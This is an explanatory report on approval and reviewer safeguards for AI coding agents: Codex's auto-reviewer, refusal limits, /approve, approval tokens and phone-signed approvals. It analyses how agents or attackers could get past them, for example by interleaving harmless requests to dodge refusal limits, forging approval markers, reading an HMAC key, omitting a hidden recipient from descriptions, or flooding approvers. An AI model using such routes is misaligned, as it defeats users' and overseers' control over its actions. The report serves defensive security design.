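Under its written policy, the reviewer should block actions that send private data to untrusted destinations, search for credentials, weaken security broadly or permanently, or risk serious damage that can't be undone. OpenAI (2026) explains in a May post about its own use of Codex that the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorized it.

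Users and organizations can edit the policy, and an organization's version takes precedence. A user's version is in a personal settings file, which is normally outside the folders the agent can write to. The agent would have to request permission to change the file, and the reviewer would then be deciding on a change to its own rules.

### A reviewer that reads the agent's messages

The reviewer receives the exact action the agent wants to take and a shortened transcript, which includes the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, sees neither the agent's prose nor the tool results.

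The extra material helps the reviewer trace where a detail came from. If a user writes "cancel my job", the tool results may show whether the agent picked that user's job, whereas Claude Code's classifier has to block the action. The reviewer may also recognize that an instruction to upload a file came from a web page, not the user.

But planted text that misleads the agent can now reach the reviewer too, and an attacker can write some of it for the reviewer. The agent can also argue for its own request. Anthropic's classifier caught fewer overreaching actions when given this extra material. Trębacz and colleagues report no such comparison, so it's unclear whether Codex's reviewer has the same weakness.

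OpenAI has tried to limit this influence. An early version of the reviewer's instructions, in Codex's open-source code, told it to treat the transcript, the tool results and the planned action as untrusted evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI also changed what the reviewer is shown when a blocked command comes up for a retry. The reviewer gets the sandbox or network error as the reason, without the agent's justification. The agent can presumably still argue for the retry in its visible messages.

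*Add guardian approval MVP*, the code change that introduced the reviewer, makes it ignore the user's command rules and rely on built-in safety checks. Otherwise, a user's rule allowing every Python command could also have approved commands the reviewer ran during a review.

In long conversations, if the user's messages alone exceeded the space available, Codex used to replace the whole transcript with a note saying it was omitted. The reviewer might then not see the tool call that explained a network request. Owen Lin of OpenAI fixed this in *codex-rs*, the main part of Codex's code, by keeping a shortened transcript instead. Shortening can still remove something important, such as a restriction the user typed hours earlier. OpenAI was still adjusting the reviewer's input in November, when version 0.170.0 reserved space in it for some command results, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates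 & Release Notes* (2026).

### Seven refusals in 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. The agent continued in a safer way after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. The ratios depend on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox.

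In a March sample of requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1 percent. This suggests that it rarely blocks actions users would allow. The result provides little evidence about safety, because users approve nearly everything.

Real sessions contain few dangerous actions, so OpenAI used artificial cases to test safety. The reviewer stopped 90.3 percent of the overreaching actions, which involved unintended data transfers, weakened security or irreversible changes. It stopped 99.3 percent of the prompt injection cases that tried to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. The injection figure drops to 90.2 percent when it includes attempts to delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

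The reviewer therefore missed nearly one in ten of the overreaching actions. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 17 percent that Claude Code's classifier missed in March, because Anthropic tested real actions and the reviewer was tested on artificial ones. If the reviewer caught real overreach at the same rate, and all seven refusals in the illustration were correct, it would have missed about one overreaching action among the 713 it approved. But some refusals may have been false alarms, and artificial cases may be easier or harder to judge than real ones.

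In April, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to do little reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted.

### Stopping after repeated refusals

Coding agents usually respond to a failed command by trying another way to get the same result. After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround or by running the action indirectly. If the reviewer times out, Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals.

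The instruction works only if the agent obeys it, so the Codex harness also counts refusals. It ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Trębacz and colleagues say that stopping after repeated refusals makes the agent less likely to game the reviewer.

Any result other than a refusal resets the count of three, so an agent could avoid the first limit by putting harmless requests between its attempts at a forbidden action. With enough of them, it would also stay below ten refusals in any 50 reviews and avoid the second limit. At the 9.7 percent miss rate from OpenAI's artificial cases, the same rough calculation as for Claude Code's classifier gives a 26 percent chance that at least one of three attempts gets through, and a 64 percent chance for ten. The reviewer can see earlier attempts in the transcript, so the real chances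 are probably lower.

### Picking one action from the list

A user who disagrees with a refusal can type /approve in the terminal. According to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, Codex then lists up to ten recent refusals from the same conversation, and the user picks one and confirms it. The approval covers one retry of that exact action in the same context, and a similar command needs its own approval.

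The agent therefore can't use an approval for one command to run another, but it might still change what the approved command does. If the command runs a script in the project folder, the agent could edit the script before the retry. OpenAI doesn't explain whether Codex checks for this, but the reviewer might notice the edit in the transcript.

OpenClaw's /approve arrives as a chat message, so OpenClaw has to check who sent it. Codex takes the command from the user's input box, so the same word on a web page or in the agent's own message doesn't open the list of refused actions.

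An agent that could type into that box might still open the list and choose an action. One possible route is a tool that the user adds, which may run outside Codex's sandbox, although *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of running one inside it. Another is computer use, a feature that lets the agent operate other applications on the user's screen. Codex asks the user to approve each application for computer use even when auto-review is on. OpenAI doesn't explain this exception, but it is sensible because an agent that controls the right window can press buttons meant for the user.

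The approved action also goes through auto-review again. The reviewer considers the user's approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. This gives Codex another chance to stop an action that the agent misled the user into approving. Hossen's browser agents told users to approve access that a web page had asked for, and a coding agent could similarly tell its user to open the list.

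The drawback is that the reviewer may wrongly refuse the same action twice. Users can then run the command themselves or loosen Codex's permissions for the rest of the session. Loosening permissions is a much broader override, and frustrated users may well choose it.

### A marker that the reviewer has to believe

The user approves a refused action outside the conversation, but Codex passes the approval to the reviewer as text, in a marker under the developer's role label. This is safer than using the user's label, which Codex also gives to project instruction files. A downloaded project could include a fake marker in one of those files.

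OpenAI doesn't explain what keeps other text from imitating the marker. The harness assigns the labels, so a web page's copy of the marker would be labeled as tool output. Ordinary code could easily tell the copy from the real marker by its label, but the reviewer is a language model, and the models that Ye and colleagues tested relied more on how a passage sounded than on its label.

The way Codex presents the conversation may make a fake marker harder to recognize. According to *codex-rs*, the reviewer receives the agent's history as text that begins with a written start line. If the real marker is part of that text, its label is also just text, and a tool result could contain copies of the marker and its label. If Codex sends the marker separately, the reviewer has a better chance of recognizing a fake. OpenAI's description of the marker doesn't make clear which method Codex uses.

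Even a successful fake marker would have limited power, because the reviewer would still have to approve the action and the marker couldn't lift a refusal that the policy doesn't let users lift. An attacker may not need a marker. The reviewer already accepts the user's ordinary messages as authorization, so it could approve a risky action the first time if it mistook other text for the user's request. The agent might supply that text itself. If it invented a user reply in one of its visible messages, as Dwyer's agent seems to have done, the reviewer would read it.

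The harness could remove some of this uncertainty because it has the user's selection. It could compare the retry with the selected action in ordinary code. The reviewer would then decide only whether the approval is sufficient.

### Actions that never reach the reviewer

In tests by people and automated attackers, OpenAI found cases where the reviewer could be misled into allowing commands the user hadn't approved. Trębacz and colleagues say the company is working on fixes but doesn't expect this kind of system to provide guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do the harm inside the sandbox, where auto-review doesn't check actions.

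An agent can do considerable damage without leaving the sandbox or triggering a review. It can delete unsaved work in the project folder, or change code that the user later runs with full access. It can also edit other coding agents' settings, which Codex doesn't protect.

Users can also create rules that let particular commands run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI uses these rules internally for routine commands, such as viewing a proposed code change. It recommends keeping them narrow, because a broad rule can remove the boundary that auto-review is supposed to guard. Other rules require fresh approval from a person for particular commands. OpenAI documented these in version 0.167.0, according to Releasebot.

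Auto-review also depends on the sandbox working correctly. Version 0.170.0, released on November 18, fixed a fault that could remove existing sandbox restrictions when permissions changed or when Codex started a child thread, a separate conversation for part of the task. An agent without these restrictions has less reason to ask for permission, so the reviewer would see fewer of its actions.

OpenAI requires its employees to run Codex inside the sandbox, and they can't override this. For agents that run continuously, such as OpenClaw, OpenAI combines auto-review with the sandbox, trusted control services, a separate identity for each agent, and monitoring.

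## Approvals tied to one exact action and signed outside the agent

Codex limits a user's approval to one retry of one command, and European Union law has a similar rule for online payments. When a customer pays someone online, the bank often asks for a second proof of identity, which produces an approval code. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the bank to tell the customer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. The bank may accept the code only once, and the code becomes invalid if the amount or payee changes. The regulation calls this form of binding dynamic linking.

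The regulation also protects what the customer sees, because a customer who is shown the wrong payee could still approve the payment with a valid code. The proofs of identity must be independent, so that stealing one doesn't weaken the others. If the customer pays and approves on the same phone, the bank must take extra measures, such as running the approval software in a separate protected area.

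Banks may skip the second proof in some cases, and these exemptions work as overrides. A customer can pay anyone on their trusted list without a code, but needs a code to change the list. Microsoft applied the same principle when it made Windows 7 require confirmation before changing the prompt level. Payments of up to €30 can also go through without a code until they reach a running limit, either €100 in total or five payments in a row. Without that limit, a thief could split one large payment into many small ones.

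Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the EU adopted its position on successor rules on October 29. Most of these rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, according to Clifford Chance (2026).

### What binding adds to a separate channel

The thieves who intercepted German banking codes in 2017 already had the customers' logins, so they could start transfers themselves. Tying each code to an amount and payee wouldn't have stopped them by itself, because they could have intercepted the code for their own transfer. A question in the European Banking Authority's *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking* describes banks that text the amount, payee and code together so that the customer can check them. This helps the customer notice a wrong payee only if the text reaches them.

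The opposite failure occurs when the channel is secure but the approval doesn't specify an action. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested a design in which the user approved an agent's run or session with a passkey, a cryptographic key that the user's phone stored and used to sign requests. The agent couldn't forge the signature, but in every trial it succeeded in substituting a different action after the approval. The substitution always failed when the approval covered the exact action.

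Many toolkits for building agents have this gap. Kodathala and colleagues could measure whether approval was tied to the exact action in eight approval mechanisms. Three blocked every attempt to change the action after approval, and one did so unless the attacker could write to its stored sessions. The other four ran a changed action. Two of these, LangGraph and Agno, accepted a bare "approve" and then ran the action with whatever details were in the saved state when the agent resumed.

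### Approving a tool or approving a call

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, defines security in a way that makes this difference provable. The definition compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker using a prompt injection can tell apart two possible values of the user's private data only when the attacker could also tell them apart through the reference agent. The injection then reveals nothing that the task wouldn't reveal anyway.

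In Dongol's example, the plan is for Alice's agent to read an email, get her approval for a reply, and send it. The agent's memory also holds private data that the plan never sends. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send that data. The model follows the instruction after Alice approves her reply but before the agent sends it.

If Alice's approval covers the sending tool, it permits the next message whatever it contains, so the attacker gets the private data. The injected message also uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks Alice's own reply. The reference agent would never have sent the data, so this agent isn't relatively secure.

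If the approval covers the exact call, the monitor blocks the injected message unless the private data exactly matches Alice's reply. Either way, the attacker receives one message containing the reply and learns nothing from its contents. Dongol checked the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

An attacker who can see when messages are sent can still learn a little. When the private data matches the reply, the injected call sends it one step early, so an early message reveals the match. This would rarely matter for an account number, since Alice is unlikely to send hers by chance, but it could matter for data with few possible values, such as a yes or no.

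The proofs apply to agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text. Coding agents usually choose each action as they go, so the proofs don't directly apply to them, although an approval that covers a whole tool leaves them open to the same substitution. Dongol's definition also covers only leaks, so it excludes an injected command that deletes files without revealing anything.

### The seven fields of an Approval Token

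Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, built a prototype for Claude Code in September that binds each approval to seven fields.

| Field | What it records | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person who gave the approval | Use of another person's approval |
| Agent | The main agent or a particular subagent | A subagent using the main agent's approval |
| Session | The conversation in which the person approved | Reuse in a later conversation |
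| Tool | The tool the agent may use, such as the shell | The same request through another tool |
| Arguments | A fingerprint of the approved text | A changed command |
| Scope | The rule the person approved | A command outside that rule |
| Expiry | The time when the approval ends | Use long afterwards |

A program called the issuer combines these fields with a secret key, using a standard function called HMAC-SHA256. Nobody can feasibly compute the result without the key:

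token = HMAC(key; principal, agent, session, tool, fingerprint of arguments, scope, expiry)

Before Claude Code runs a command, a second program, the guard, recomputes this value from the details of the request and looks for a matching token that hasn't expired. If it finds none, it blocks the command. The issuer and guard never pass the key to the agent, and they store the tokens themselves. A claim on a web page that the user has approved something therefore has no effect on the guard.

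An earlier formula left out the agent and session, so a subagent's request would have produced the same token as the main agent's, and the guard couldn't have told the two requests apart.

Users often approve a pattern, such as any command that starts the project's tests, before the agent has written a particular command. The issuer then has no command to fingerprint, so it fingerprints the pattern for the arguments field instead. The resulting token restricts who can use the approval and when, but still permits any command that matches the pattern.

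### Replaying 118 runs

Wang first recorded Claude Code working on ordinary tasks without the token or an attacker. Each setup included a permission rule and a way to detect when the agent exceeded it. Wang then fed the tool calls from 118 of these runs to the guard to see which calls it would have blocked.

| What Wang counted as a failure | Runs | Failures without the token | Failures with the token |
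|---|---|---|---|
| A subagent used the main agent's approval | 19 | 18 | 0 |
| A session used an earlier session's approval | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| An approved test command read an extra file | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| An approved commit included an extra file | 20 | 9 | 8 |
| The command's description omitted the file it touched | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| The agent reached the network through an unapproved tool | 19 | 0 | 0 |

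The token eliminated the first two kinds of failure, as expected, because the guard blocks any mismatch in the agent or session. The session test was artificial because Claude Code's saved rules don't record a session, so Wang made up an identifier for the earlier one. In six live runs, three for each kind, the guard again blocked every attempt, but none of the agents finished its task. Wang hasn't tested whether the guard can block unwanted reuse while allowing reuse that the user wants.

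That matters because the user may have intended some of the behavior counted as failures. Wang assumes that an approval covers only the agent and session that received it. But Claude Code lets users save a rule for later sessions, and someone who does so presumably wants it to apply there. Tying every rule to one session would bring back the prompts this person chose to avoid and the risk of approval fatigue.

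The tests also used only tokens made from existing rules. Wang hasn't tested the issuer with Claude Code's live permission prompts, and the current version creates a token without checking that anyone has given approval.

### A commit that included an extra file

The commit test shows how an approved command can do more than the user expected even when nobody has attacked the agent. The developer has approved one exact command, which commits changes with the message "wip" (work in progress). The project has a hook, a script that Git runs before each commit, which adds every changed file to the commit. One of those files contains scratch notes with an edit the developer never meant to commit. The agent runs the approved command word for word, and the commit includes the notes.

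This happened in 9 of 20 runs (45 percent), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 66 percent. In ten others, the agent tried a narrower commit, such as one naming only the source file, and Claude Code blocked it because the command didn't match the approved text. The exact-match rule therefore allowed a command that committed more than the developer had approved, while blocking attempts to commit less.

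The token would have changed the result in only one run, where the agent had added a harmless status command after the commit. Claude Code accepted the longer text, but the guard required an exact match. In the other eight runs, every field was correct because the token identifies the command, and this was the command the developer had approved. The extra file came from a script that the command triggered.

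A separate test had a similar problem. The rule allowed a common command for displaying files, but in all 20 runs the computer first found a different program with the same name, and that program changed a file. In one run, the model declined to use its read permission to write, but its earlier read had already changed the file. Wang didn't replay these runs through the guard, which would probably have allowed them because all the fields matched.

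Checking whether the project had changed since the approval wouldn't have helped with the commit, because the hook already existed when the approval was given. Wang suggests examining a project's hooks and scripts before granting an approval, but hasn't built a tool for this. A thorough examination would be difficult because one script can start another. For commits, a simpler option might be to show the developer the final list of files before the agent publishes anything. For the test command that read an extra file, a sandbox could block access to that file, whichever program tried to open it.

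### A key the agent could have read

The issuer and guard never give the agent the key, but Wang's prototype kept it in a file that the agent's user account could read. The guard checked only shell commands and web requests, so the agent could have opened the key file with Claude Code's file-reading tool. A shell command could also have read the file if a rule for displaying files was broad enough. An agent with the key could compute valid tokens itself.

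Wang didn't test whether an agent would look for the key, and calls this the most important gap in the argument that the key is safe. A real deployment would need to keep the key somewhere the agent's account can't reach, such as a separate account, a secrets service or a security chip.

HMAC uses the same key to create a token and to check it, so any program that can check tokens can also forge them. A digital signature is created with a private key, which can stay on the user's phone, and checked with a public key, so an agent that reads the public key can't use it to forge a signature.

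### Signing the action on a phone

Kodathala and colleagues built an approval system that uses such signatures. A gateway on a separate computer controls access to email, payments and other services. When an action needs approval, the process is as follows:

1. The agent sends the gateway the action it wants to take, such as an email with its recipients and text.
2. The gateway puts the action into a standard form, stores it and computes its fingerprint. The agent receives only a reference number.
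3. The user opens the gateway's page on a phone and sees a card that the gateway has built from the stored action.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs the fingerprint along with the reference number and a random value.
5. When the agent asks again, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored action. If the agent has sent different details this time, the gateway refuses.

The private key stays on the phone, where the agent's machine can't reach it. An agent might still try to register its own key before the user does and then approve its own requests. To prevent this, the gateway requires a one-time code to register a user's first key, and the user receives that code through another channel.

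The phone doesn't display the fingerprint it signs, so the user relies on the gateway's page to show the matching action. Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. They proved that no action runs unless the user approved that action, assuming that the page shows the action accurately, only the user can register the first key, and the user decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

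### When the agent writes the description

In one of their tests, the user asks the agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address and leaves it out of an otherwise accurate description of the email. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the email when they saw only the agent's description and refused it when they saw the gateway's card, which listed both recipients in its title.

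The approval card's title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path. The card also marks invisible characters, which an attacker could use to push the harmful part of a command off the screen. It shows the agent's explanation in a collapsed box labeled as untrusted.

Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30 percent when they read the agent's description and 98 percent when they read the card. The 30 percent figure depends heavily on which attacks the test included. The models never caught a hidden recipient from the description, because the description left it out, but they caught 96 percent of lookalike web addresses, because the description repeated them. Claude Code and Codex already give their reviewing models the actual command, so the comparison matters most for products where the agent writes the approval request itself.

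With the card, the models also refused 16 percent of harmless requests, compared with none when they saw the description. In 88 of these 103 refusals, the model objected to a placeholder that the test used instead of a real message. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 percent.

Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 attack cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, using simulated approvers instead of people. With an approver that compared the displayed action perfectly with the user's task, 54 percent of attacks succeeded when the agent wrote the description and 3 percent when the gateway built the card. With an approver that believed the agent's explanation whenever it appeared, 54 percent succeeded in both cases, but only 5 percent did when the card left the explanation out. These results depend on how the simulated approvers work, but Microsoft's lab study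 of Vista prompts, which involved people, is consistent with them.

The phone itself made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer gave the same results as the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed because only the phone version offered to approve similar actions in advance. But the simulated attacker never controlled the computer's screen, so a separate device should matter more for browser agents and other agents that can click on the screen.

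Repeated requests remained a problem with both the card and the phone. Even with limits on how many requests the agent could send, flooding a simulated approver succeeded in 45 to 60 percent of trials.

### Asking on another device or page

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) sets out a standard called CIBA that lets a user work on one device and give consent on another. According to Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow*, an application sends a request to an authorization server and receives a transaction number. The user responds on a phone while the application keeps checking for an answer. If the user agrees, the server gives the application a token. The Belgian identity service itsme offers CIBA to its partners, and the login company Auth0 offers it for AI agents.

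CIBA keeps the user's login credentials on the phone, but the token goes to the application. If the application runs on the agent's machine, the agent may be able to reach the token, and whoever holds such a token can generally use it. The application also supplies the details the user sees. ConnectID (2026), an Australian version of the standard, requires a readable statement of purpose in a field called the binding message, but this message doesn't by itself limit what the token permits. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the application specify details, such as an amount and payee, in a form the service can check.

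The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, gives a tool's server two ways to ask the user a question. According to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation*, form mode sends the question and answer through the agent's application, while URL mode sends the user to a web page outside it. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced URL mode for logins, payments and other sensitive steps. Agent Client Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to code editors, adopted both modes in July 2026.

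Form mode passes on whatever text the server wrote. In a local test by Kodathala and colleagues, payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both payments went through once the user accepted.

MCP's July 2026 version uses form mode for non-sensitive data and URL mode for credentials, according to Vercel. This split works better for passwords than for approvals. Approval to delete a database isn't secret, so it could go through a form, but a forged approval might do as much damage as a stolen password.

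URL mode also doesn't protect an approval if the link opens in a signed-in browser that the agent controls. The page should require something the agent's machine doesn't have, such as a passkey on the user's phone. The service also has to check that the action it carries out is the one the page displayed, much as Hossen's check compared each request with the user's task.
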